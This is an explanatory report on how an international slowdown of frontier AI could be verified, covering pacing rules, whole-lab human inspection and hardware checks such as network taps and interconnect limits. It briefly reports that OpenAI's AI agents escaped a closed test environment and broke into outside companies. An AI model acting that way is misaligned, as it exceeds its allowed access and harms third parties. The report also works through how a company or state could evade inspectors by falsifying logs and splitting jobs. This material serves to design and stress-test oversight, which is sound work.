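# Verifying an international slowdown of frontier AI through auditors inside the major companies

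## What a verified slowdown would mean

A verified slowdown of frontier AI is an agreement between two or more states to limit how quickly the most capable AI systems appear, with each state able to check that the others comply. No such agreement exists. Most proposals concern the United States and China, home to the leading frontier AI companies, which develop systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Whether an agreement could work depends largely on how much of these companies' work an outsider can see and understand.

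### How companies build a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the first large training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a vast body of general data, much of it text and code. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Post-training then refines the model's skills and behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also set it tasks, such as repairing software, and adjust the weights to favour whatever led to success.

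Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Companies sell inference to customers, but they also use a great deal of it themselves, because a model in post-training has to produce many attempts to be graded. Researchers also run experiments, mostly smaller training runs that show whether a new idea is worth trying at full size. All of this draws on the same stock of chips. Computing power, or compute, is usually measured in chip-hours or FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

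AI progress comes from more compute and from better ideas, and the two can partly replace each other. A more efficient algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer operations. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. These facts complicate regulating AI by counting FLOP. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better algorithms could let a permitted training run produce the very capability the limit was meant to prevent, and that some models gain new abilities from extra inference without a new training run.

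Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, could produce new ideas faster. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) divide the necessary skills into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments should get the chips). If models had both, each generation could help build the next without human researchers setting the pace.

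The evidence that full automation would cause a sudden acceleration is mixed. In one open-ended research project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. But IFP also notes that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in general capabilities as of August 2026. Full automation might only keep the present trend going, for instance if good training data runs short.

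### What pacing means

Pacing means deliberately controlling how soon AI systems above a given level of capability appear. Very different rules could count as pacing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, set out several in *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the open letter described below.

The bluntest form of slowdown is a pause. A government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. Some progress would still continue, because human engineers could keep making inference cheaper and companies could stockpile data for when the pause ends.

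Under a slowdown, development continues with fewer resources. In the group's example, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable.

A government can also restrict only particular activities. The group's example is a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research. A company could still train a stronger model but could not immediately use it to develop its successor. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and prefers a limit of this sort. It would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and redirect a company's chips and staff once it crosses a threshold. AI might still improve much faster under such limits than it does today.

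The AI Futures Project would ideally go further and cap risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, though it concedes that such a cap would be hard to run well. ChinaTalk does not count withholding a finished model from the public as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing in the meantime.

An auditor is an outsider who has access to a company's non-public systems, records or staff and checks whether the company keeps to a rule. The auditor's work depends a good deal on which rule is chosen. Under a pause, any training run is a breach. A quota requires honest accounts of how chip-hours were used, and a limit on activities requires somebody to judge what a piece of work is for.

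### Why rivals race, and what verification changes

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would both rather hold back together than race each other. But a rival who races alone pulls ahead, and one who holds back alone falls behind, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Even a government with no wish to pull ahead may race if it suspects the other side of racing in secret. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

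Verification affects both the suspicion that others will cheat and the temptation to cheat. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) starts from the premise that states will often refuse to bind themselves unless their counterparts do the same, and that an agreement a party can break unnoticed will hardly change what anyone does. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are early, meaning they appear before the cheating party has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning inspectors would very probably notice the breach.

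For a slowdown to hold, the other side must be able to detect a breach and respond before the cheat gains a lead it cannot close. Suppose a secret project needs twelve months to build such a lead, and the other side needs one month to restart its own programme. If inspectors find the project in the second month, the cheat has gained a three-month head start but lost the agreement. If they find it in month eleven, the response comes too late. Discovery after a company has trained and copied the forbidden model, in Daley's phrase, "provides information, not a warning." Inspection doesn't have to provide certainty, but it does have to be fast, because the real margins seem to be thin. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, and guesses that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

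No monitoring system can make a state want restraint, as Daley also stresses. A government that believes a large enough lead would be permanent has reason to refuse an agreement. Even if both sides want one, they still have to agree on how much doubt to accept, and instruments cannot settle that question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismologists set neither number. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

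The nuclear record also gives some hope. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that the foreseeable difficulties with AI are no worse than those arms controllers have managed before, provided that states prepare. States would need ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete system that they could quickly complete once they had the political will.

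### Checking a company and checking a state

A government that checks its own companies can use the law to compel testimony, protect whistleblowers and punish lies. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with roughly the access of a privileged employee should be enough to verify compliance with domestic rules, and that interviews with potential whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh. It thinks a company is unlikely to physically tamper with its own data centres to deceive the auditors.

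An inspector, an auditor who acts for another state under an international agreement, has a harder job because the government that should punish cheating may be helping the company cheat. A state can lend a company its intelligence services or interfere with equipment before it reaches the data centre. It can also run a project elsewhere on undeclared compute, which means chips it has not reported and no inspector watches. The AI Futures Project therefore wants an international deal to use hardware-based verification, meaning checks through features of the chips or devices attached to the computers. Its main example is the network tap, which records the data passing over a cable in a data centre for checking. The two states would also have to agree on who the auditors are. If a crisis caught them unprepared, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time.

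A verified slowdown would gain time. The group estimates that a country slowing down alone can gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in a September 2026 essay, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

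### Three families of methods

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect violations and sort them into three groups by whose cooperation they need. A state can use the first group on its own. These methods are called "national technical means", a term from nuclear arms control. Access-dependent methods need the permission of the suspected state. Hardware-dependent methods need agreed rules for the design of advanced chips, so the manufacturers must cooperate.

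| Family | Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat, seen by satellite | Build underground; pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
| | Whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects known to insiders | Keep the project small and its staff isolated |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use that points to a large cluster of chips | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
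| | Customs data analysis | Unexplained surges in chip imports | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, and logs of their use | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant can make, and of what kind | Hide production lines |
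| | AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code or training, through records and interviews | Hide code; move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Where each advanced chip is | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, which the chip itself signals | Modify the chip's built-in software; spread training over many sites |

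Each family of methods has a weakness. Satellites and customs records can point to a large building full of chips but reveal little about the software running inside. Inspections reveal much more and have plenty of precedent (the New START treaty allowed 18 a year between the United States and Russia), but a host state can refuse entry. New chip features would not affect chips already in circulation. The authors therefore want to layer the methods so that one covers the gaps in another. Some methods also depend on each other. Visitors to a data centre can count chips, but they will probably need the chips' activity logs to tell whether a forbidden training run took place there.

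Later work classifies verification methods differently. *Verification for International AI Governance* separates new features inside chips, which would take several years to spread, from devices placed elsewhere in a data centre, which engineers might build and install with as little as several months of focused effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western authors, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

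The 2024 list by Wasil and colleagues covers unauthorised data centres and training runs but leaves the detection of forbidden inference to later research. That gap has since become more serious, because much of automated AI research is inference, with models writing code and planning experiments on chips that a company may legitimately own. Breaches of a rule against such research are harder to inspect for than breaches of a limit on training. Developers of verification tools have begun to address this problem. One of them is Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such tools and so has an interest in the matter. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of verifying a company's claim that the model it uses for internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

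### How the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 the demand for a slowdown came mostly from outside the industry. Axios traces the change to three disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code, and called for a global mechanism to coordinate a pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

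A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance beyond human understanding and control, and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the request is to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, so people who doubt that the time has come could still sign. IFP objects that the letter offers no specific justification for its claims and that many different policies would satisfy its request.

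More than 1,100 people had signed on the first day, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. But OpenAI's own statement was guarded and referred to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google responded with a general commitment to safe development, quoted in Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

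The signatories had asked for tools without saying which, and there are three main views on whether adequate ones exist. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that human inspectors with broad access to the companies could verify a slowdown without new technology. It calls this approach whole-lab inspection. The AI Futures Project also relies on auditors, but holds that they need the support of hardware-based checks when dealing with a rival state. Others consider a verified slowdown unachievable or unwise. One of them, Gladstone AI co-founder Jeremie Harris, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter and that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt is still missing.

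## The view that human auditors are enough

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja argued for whole-lab inspection in AI Frontiers, an online publication, on 5 August 2026, eight days after the open letter. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, where Choussat studies the geopolitics of AI and Khoja does technical and policy research. They credit the premise to Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. They think political will is the only thing missing for a verified slowdown.

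### Giving up secrecy instead of waiting for technology

The two authors respond to an argument they attribute to sceptics of a deal. It starts from the claim that no state will accept monitoring that exposes its companies' secrets, so any monitoring device would have to confirm that a company obeys a rule while revealing nothing else. Such devices cannot yet withstand a determined government that possesses the chips. Its engineers might extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its reports and then forge reports, or use a laser to flip single bits in a chip's memory. On this view, a slowdown has to wait for years of research.

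Choussat and Khoja argue that if two states let each other's inspectors look at nearly everything, they don't need a device that proves one narrow fact and hides the rest. This largely removes the engineering problem but creates a political one, because each government has to consent to being watched. "Political will" here therefore means the will to slow down and also the will to admit a rival's inspectors to the country's most valuable companies.

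The authors expect that political will could appear quickly. Mass unemployment, terrorism that AI makes easier, or an AI system out of human control would hurt both the United States and China, whichever had built the system. In their scenario, the United States slows its own companies after a domestic shock, then offers China a reciprocal audit. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept, because in an open race it could not make sure that the Americans were not deploying AI recklessly. They add that states can already steal much of what inspectors would learn, and that the chip industry is too concentrated for anyone to hide a large project easily.

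### What an inspector could learn

The proposal would give auditors broad physical access to the companies, permission to question staff, and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry. It lists these briefly. The value of each depends on how an AI company does its work.

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, note their serial numbers and follow the cables between rooms. A company that had installed more chips than it declared would have trouble explaining the extra ones. Choussat and Khoja also want inspectors to confirm that a company's emergency shut-off switches work and that it has refitted certain data centres so that they can run models but not pre-train them. An inspector who spends months in the offices with the research teams learns who works on what, and would notice if forty engineers belonged to no declared project.

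In company email, chat channels and shared documents, staff explain to each other what they are doing and why. An inspector who reads these could find a plan to break the rules before anyone has started a job on the chips. They also help to expose false labels. If a team has registered a project as safety research but discusses it in chat as the next flagship model, the inspector can ask the team to explain the discrepancy.

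Work logs record experiments and the jobs that people submit to the computers. A typical entry gives the date, the person responsible, the settings and the result. One entry may look harmless, but an inspector who reads a series of them can see that a team has spent two months improving a training method that the agreement forbids. If the logs also cover AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), the inspector can see how long an agent worked without a human checking it, which would reveal a breach of the proposed limit on such work.

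A code repository stores successive versions of a company's programs, usually with the author, time and reviewer of each change. It would show preparations for a forbidden training run, perhaps weeks before the run began, and automated research in which AI systems write and approve changes with no person involved. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the matter who said that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects. Staff had complained that this was a security weakness. The same openness would help an inspector, but OpenAI has begun to tighten its internal security, and in a company that restricts access project by project, an inspector would need separate permission for each one.

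Compute telemetry is data that the machines record automatically, such as which chips are busy, how heavily they are used and how much power they draw. An inspector can use it to add up chip-hours by team and purpose, which is the evidence needed to check a quota such as the AI Futures Project's 5%. A company that reported 5% and used 15% would have to explain the difference.

Interviews can reveal things missing from company records, such as an order a manager gave aloud or conversations a team moved to personal phones. Inspectors can ask several people the same question separately and compare their answers. An interview also gives an employee with doubts a chance to speak privately with someone from outside the company.

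### Seeing without controlling

Choussat and Khoja write that inspectors would have "the visibility of a CISO without requiring the powers of an operator." A CISO, or chief information security officer, is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. Security staff need a view across the whole company, including systems that most employees never open, to notice an intruder or a dishonest employee. An operator can also start and stop jobs, change code, and delete files. Read-only access would let an inspector open a record but not alter it.

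With this restriction, the company need not fear that a rival's inspector will sabotage a training run or insert a flaw into its code. If inspectors report a violation, the company also cannot easily claim that they planted the evidence.

The proposal does not keep inspectors to read-only access throughout. It also describes them limiting how long AI agents may work alone, preventing AI systems from starting training runs, and refusing permission to deploy a model whose capabilities have grown too much. Read-only access allows none of this. The proposal makes sense if the agreement sets the limits, the inspectors check compliance, and each government enforces the limits on its own companies, but then an inspector who finds a breach depends on the host government to end it. A smaller gap is that measuring a model's capabilities requires running it on test questions, so inspectors would have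 to supervise the company's own tests or gain the right to run the model themselves.

No team of humans could read everything that a large company writes. The authors therefore suggest that inspectors direct AI systems, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the records and pass possible violations to a person for review. The tools for this partly exist, since OpenAI has an internal AI tool that finds company documents. According to a court filing that The Indian Express describes, an engineer used that tool to learn which officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have charged the engineer with hiding a recording device in an OpenAI conference room.

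Suppose a company has 4,000 employees who each produce 100 messages and documents a day, and the AI reader wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. Inspectors would then face about 400 false alarms a day. They could reduce that number by first identifying the largest computing jobs and then reading only what the people responsible for them wrote.

Missed violations are harder to deal with. A company that supplies the AI reader could train it to overlook certain things. An outside model would need access to the company's files, probably on machines inside the building so that the files never leave. Inspectors could test either model by mixing invented violations into a copy of the records and counting how many it finds.

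### An unapproved training run, from start to finish

Suppose an agreement forbids companies to train a new general-purpose model without the approval of both governments. A fictitious American company, Northfield, has 100,000 chips in one data centre. It has declared that 80,000 serve customers and 20,000 do approved research. Its managers decide to train a new model secretly, using 10,000 chips from the customer pool for 40 days, or 9.6 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2024.

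An engineer submits the run to the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to pieces of work, and labels it a load test. On the second morning a Chinese inspector sorts all current jobs by chip-hours used. Choussat and Khoja recommend that inspectors examine the biggest jobs first and ask what they are for. The load test is near the top of the list. It occupies 10,000 chips and has no end date, although Northfield's earlier load tests took a few hours.

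The inspector turns to the power records. Customers send fewer requests at night, so the machines that serve them normally use less electricity then. In this part of the building, electricity use has stayed almost level for two nights. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 10,000 chips draw about 15 megawatts around the clock. The inspector checks the electricity meter and finds the same figure.

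The job record also lists the version of the code running on the chips. A load test only needs to make a model produce output, but this code adjusts the model's weights after each step and reads from a large data set that doesn't appear in any approved project. Two engineers wrote the changes three weeks earlier, and a third approved them.

The inspector's AI reader searches the chat channels for the three names. Hardware faults are common when training on thousands of chips, and someone has to restart the run when it stops. The reader finds messages from three in the morning about a failed machine, followed by a cheerful exchange about how fast the model's error rate is falling. Inspectors interview the engineers separately on the third day. One describes a test of customer software, and another says she cannot discuss the project.

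By the end of that day the run has used 720,000 chip-hours, or 7.5% of what it needs. The inspectors report to both governments but cannot stop the run themselves. China can then demand that the United States shut it down while the model is still far from finished.

Northfield could have tried harder to hide the job. If the managers delete it from the scheduler, 10,000 chips appear to be idle while drawing 15 megawatts. If they instead book the chip-hours as customer service, they have to invent enough customers to keep an eighth of the serving pool busy, with matching requests, answers and bills. They also need harmless code that could plausibly produce this load, with a history that begins before the job did. The engineers must stop using company chat, yet still come in at night for repairs that appear in other records. Everyone involved has to learn the same story. Each day of real activity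 also creates new records that the false ones must match, and if the inspectors keep copies, Northfield cannot go back and correct earlier mistakes.

Checking several records is better than checking one. Suppose Northfield has to falsify five records, and each falsification has an 80% chance of surviving inspection. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five survive is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In practice they are not fully independent, because the group that runs the logging software might be able to alter several records with one change, especially with help from a state intelligence service. It is harder to make a physical meter and the memories of a few dozen employees match the false records.

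The case is also easy because the run has no permitted explanation and uses declared chips. If Northfield had presented the run as approved safety training, the records might all have agreed, and inspectors would have had to judge what the work was for. They would have had no records to compare if the run had used undeclared chips.

### Whether companies already keep these records

Choussat and Khoja expect inspection to be quick to set up because the companies have already built the monitoring. They write that giving inspectors full visibility would probably take little more than connecting the existing logs and granting permission to read them. To support this, they claim that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate work. Public evidence supports that claim only for some staff at a few companies.

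Meta is the best-documented case. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company began installing tracking software on the work computers of its American staff. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to collect data for teaching AI systems how people use software. According to Jacobs, in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*, internal documents seen by Reuters listed more than 200 apps and websites covered by the tracking, and the software captured the contents of emails and messages. Some employees concluded that it also logged code changes and whatever they copied and pasted. A Meta spokesperson called those claims "fundamentally inaccurate" without answering the specific points. If the employees were right, an inspector with this data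 could have followed an engineer's workday almost click by click.

But Meta had switched the programme off about six weeks before the proposal for whole-lab inspection appeared. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*, the company discovered a flaw on 18 June that exposed the recordings to other employees, and engineers issued a fix within four hours. The fix failed, and on 22 June an engineer warned that everyone at Meta could still open the databases, and the company suspended the programme. In mid-September Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still reported it as suspended.

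Staff had opposed the programme from the start. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, and Meta said it would be optional if it came back. Accounts of the programme's value conflict. A manager said in July that Meta had not used the data to train its latest models, while the executive Andrew Bosworth told staff that it had been more useful than the company expected.

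The evidence for other companies is weaker. Elon Musk's xAI told the "tutors" who help train its chatbot Grok to install a tool called Hubstaff by 11 July 2025. People Matters, citing a Business Insider investigation, reports that the tool monitors screen activity and can track mouse movements and keystrokes during working hours. But tutors do not design or launch large training runs, so recordings of their work would have been little help in the Northfield case.

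Holmes and Mann's *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* also reports that Microsoft's leaders hope to train coding models on what its roughly 100,000 software engineers have written. The plan would use finished code, which a company stores anyway, and doesn't imply that Microsoft records screens or keystrokes. No comparable report has appeared about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The reports on these American companies also don't show what Chinese developers record, although a treaty would depend equally on those developers.

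This claim is weak, but the proposal depends little on it. The case at Northfield depended on the scheduler, the power meter, the code and the chat messages, and the inspector never needed a recording of anyone's screen. Companies have their own reasons to keep such records. Thousands of engineers cannot share a pool of chips without a system that tracks who is using them, and researchers who keep no results have to repeat their experiments. Choussat and Khoja's claim that companies constantly save logs of experiments and submitted jobs is better supported.

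Relying on systems that companies run for their own purposes is risky because a company can turn them off, as Meta did within hours for a reason unrelated to inspectors. An agreement would therefore have to specify which records a company must keep and for how long, and treat an unexplained gap as a possible violation. It would also have to protect the collected data better than Meta did.

### From seeing to robust verification

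The authors are sometimes cautious, writing that inspectors "would likely be capable" of verifying detailed restrictions. Elsewhere they call robust verification with low-tech methods "completely feasible". That is a much stronger claim than saying inspectors would see a great deal, because in security a robust check is one that still works when somebody is trying to defeat it.

The more modest claim is well supported. Inspectors with the access described could see which large jobs run on declared chips, who started them and what code they use. An ordinary company acting without its government's help would struggle to hide a large training run from them for long. The paper compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway unnoticed by air traffic control. That comparison is fair for a run on 10,000 chips but fits small experiments less well, because a large company may run thousands of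 them in a week and they look much alike.

We could call the verification robust only if we knew that the records would stay reliable even when a government helps to falsify them. The tricks cited against privacy-preserving devices are still possible when a human reads the output. A state that can make a chip misreport its workload can feed the same false figures into the telemetry. Inspectors can compare those figures with other evidence, which makes the fraud more laborious and more likely to fail, but nobody knows by how much. Robust verification also requires that inspectors can recognise forbidden work and that no large stock of chips is outside their view.

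The case for human auditors rests on reasoning and on comparisons with banks, power plants and Cold War arms inspections. It includes no trial in which a company tried to hide a run from people with this access. A company could conduct such a trial without a treaty by asking one of its own teams to hide a training run, giving outside auditors read-only access, and measuring how long they took to find it. Repeating the trial with a team that controls the logging software would give some idea of what a state could do.

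### Inspection as a bridge

Choussat and Khoja call better verification tools, ones that protect secrets and resist hostile states, "nice", and object only to making them a condition for starting. They argue that joint inspection alone could be enough for "many years of delay", giving the two countries ample time to develop more sophisticated measures. If one side later threw the inspectors out, they think the other could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage.

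Sending inspectors in first would help engineers design monitoring devices. Today, those engineers have to guess how someone would cheat and what a normal workload looks like. Inspectors who had spent a year inside the companies would know much more about both, and could say which checks would save the most labour.

The paper doesn't calculate how many years inspection could last, and steadily improving algorithms would make it harder. If, for example, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years Northfield could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute, or 1.2 million chip-hours. That is 1,250 chips for 40 days, which would no longer stand out at the top of the scheduler's list. A slowdown that also restricted research would weaken the trend, but universities and companies outside the agreement would keep publishing better methods.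 Each year the inspectors would have to examine smaller jobs, and therefore many more of them.

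## The view that auditors need hardware-based checks behind them

Northfield's managers had to deceive the inspectors without help. A government could help a company's managers do this, so the AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware checks before any international deal. With those checks, the evidence would depend less on what the host chooses to show.

### When a state helps the company

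Suppose the American government decides that Northfield's secret training run matters more than the treaty. It controls the site, so it can declare a room off limits on security grounds, or delay the inspectors for a day while technicians hide evidence of the run. It can also prosecute staff, so an engineer who would have told a domestic auditor the truth about her employer may face prison for telling a Chinese inspector the same thing.

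The records become less useful too. Northfield had only about a one-in-three chance of getting five separately falsified records past the inspectors. If a government team writes one program that generates all five from the same false story, that chance could approach the 80% assumed for a single record, and inspectors could no longer take agreement between the records as a sign of honesty.

Even a method as simple as sorting jobs by size works less well when the customer is a state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, rate the feasibility of detecting training by the number of chips a job uses as low. A very large job stands out among those of a cloud company's many customers, but a state is in effect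 a single customer and can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

Deception on this scale could still fail, since each official who joins is one more person who might talk. But a government deciding whether to give up its lead in AI will probably want better odds of catching the deception.

An instrument could improve those odds by recording the computers' activity before the host can edit the record. Both sides would have to examine the instrument, since the host will suspect that a device from its rival is also used for spying.

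### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, sets out where hardware-based checks would fit. It considers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, and that those models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. They must also account for all the computing in known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones.

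The paper proposes six layers of evidence:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which could log traces of the chips' activity.
2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips for comparison with the declared work.
3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, which help to show whether the declared work adds up to all the computing that took place.
4. Whistleblower programmes, which give staff a protected way to report a breach and a reason to use it.
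5. Interviews with staff, which may bring out inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence activities, including human sources and intercepted communications.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that a stack of them would be stronger. The gain from stacking them depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if few people know the secret and all of them are loyal, so a disciplined state weakens both at once. A power sensor does not depend on anyone's loyalty to the host. It can fail because of a poor design or a dishonest supplier, but a cheat would have to exploit one of those weaknesses as well as keep its people loyal. This is the best reason to add hardware checks, even when auditors have very broad access.

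According to the same paper, the three human layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but the three hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. A government that signed an agreement tomorrow would therefore be relying mostly on people, as Choussat and Khoja propose.

### Recording the traffic and running it again

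A network tap alone produces an enormous amount of data that the company does not want a rival to read. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose using hashes to let inspectors check the data without holding it. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

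Every cable into or out of the data centre passes through a gateway device. The device first removes places where the company could hide a message, such as the timing of each data packet or spare fields in its address label. Some fields must contain random numbers for security, so the two sides generate these jointly and neither can choose them. The device then calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the company keeps the contents.

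The company will worry that the device sends the inspectors something besides the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, therefore gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The company can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing has been added, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other.

Later, the inspectors pick a few hashes at random, and the company delivers the matching data to a separate, secured group of computers. The company cannot substitute more innocent-looking data, because the hash would no longer match. In a step called recomputation, the secured computers run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. For example, if the company says an approved model answered a customer's question, that model should give the same answer again.

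The inspectors need to check only a small sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, even if there are billions of records.

At Northfield, the managers took 10,000 of the 80,000 chips that served customers. If they invent customer traffic to cover the gap, and each chip accounts for an equal share of the records, an eighth of the records are false. Recomputing fifty records would then miss the fraud about once in 800 attempts. If the managers instead declare nothing for those chips, the tap records will look normal, but the power sensors in RAND's third layer will show 10,000 chips running heavy workloads that no one declared. The inspectors therefore need recomputation to test whether the declared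 work is real and the sensors to detect work that was left out.

Recomputation may not reproduce a model's original answer exactly, because AI chips can add up long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide information within that tolerance.

Customers' questions are another gap, because people write whatever they like and the gateway can't clean up their wording. The gateway is meant to keep the results of a forbidden computation from leaving the building, but it doesn't stop the computation itself, and it only works if the results have no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is physically watching the site, which in practice means cameras and human inspectors.

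### Data centres that can run models but not train them

Inference-only data centres offer a cruder check. Instead of working out what the chips did, inspectors make one kind of work impractical.

Large training runs divide the data among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. After each step, the groups have to exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust every weight, so that all copies stay the same. During inference, each group can handle requests independently, so a slow connection between groups hinders training far more than inference.

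For a model with 1 trillion weights and 2 bytes for each gradient, a full set of gradients comes to 2 terabytes. If the only connection out of each group is a link of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second, the speed of an ordinary home internet line, one exchange takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) treats ten seconds as a reasonable length for a training step without an interconnect limit. On that figure, the limited link makes training 16,000 times slower, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 500 years instead of less than two weeks.

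Generated text fits easily within the limit. A model produces text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow 2 bytes per token and put the output of one chip at 10,000 tokens a second or less. A rack of 72 chips then sends at most 1.4 million bytes a second, less than an eighth of what the link can carry. But chatbots often send each token in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, according to Cankaya and colleagues, and at full output the wrappers alone would need 144 million bytes a second. The operator would therefore have to send bare tokens over the link and add the wrappers outside the site.

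Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on four Nvidia A100 chips in two connected machines. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte a second during training, roughly 100,000 times the average of about 10 kilobytes a second during inference. They suggested setting an alarm at 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came fairly close to that, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the machines exceeded it, so any real scheme would need an exception for loading.

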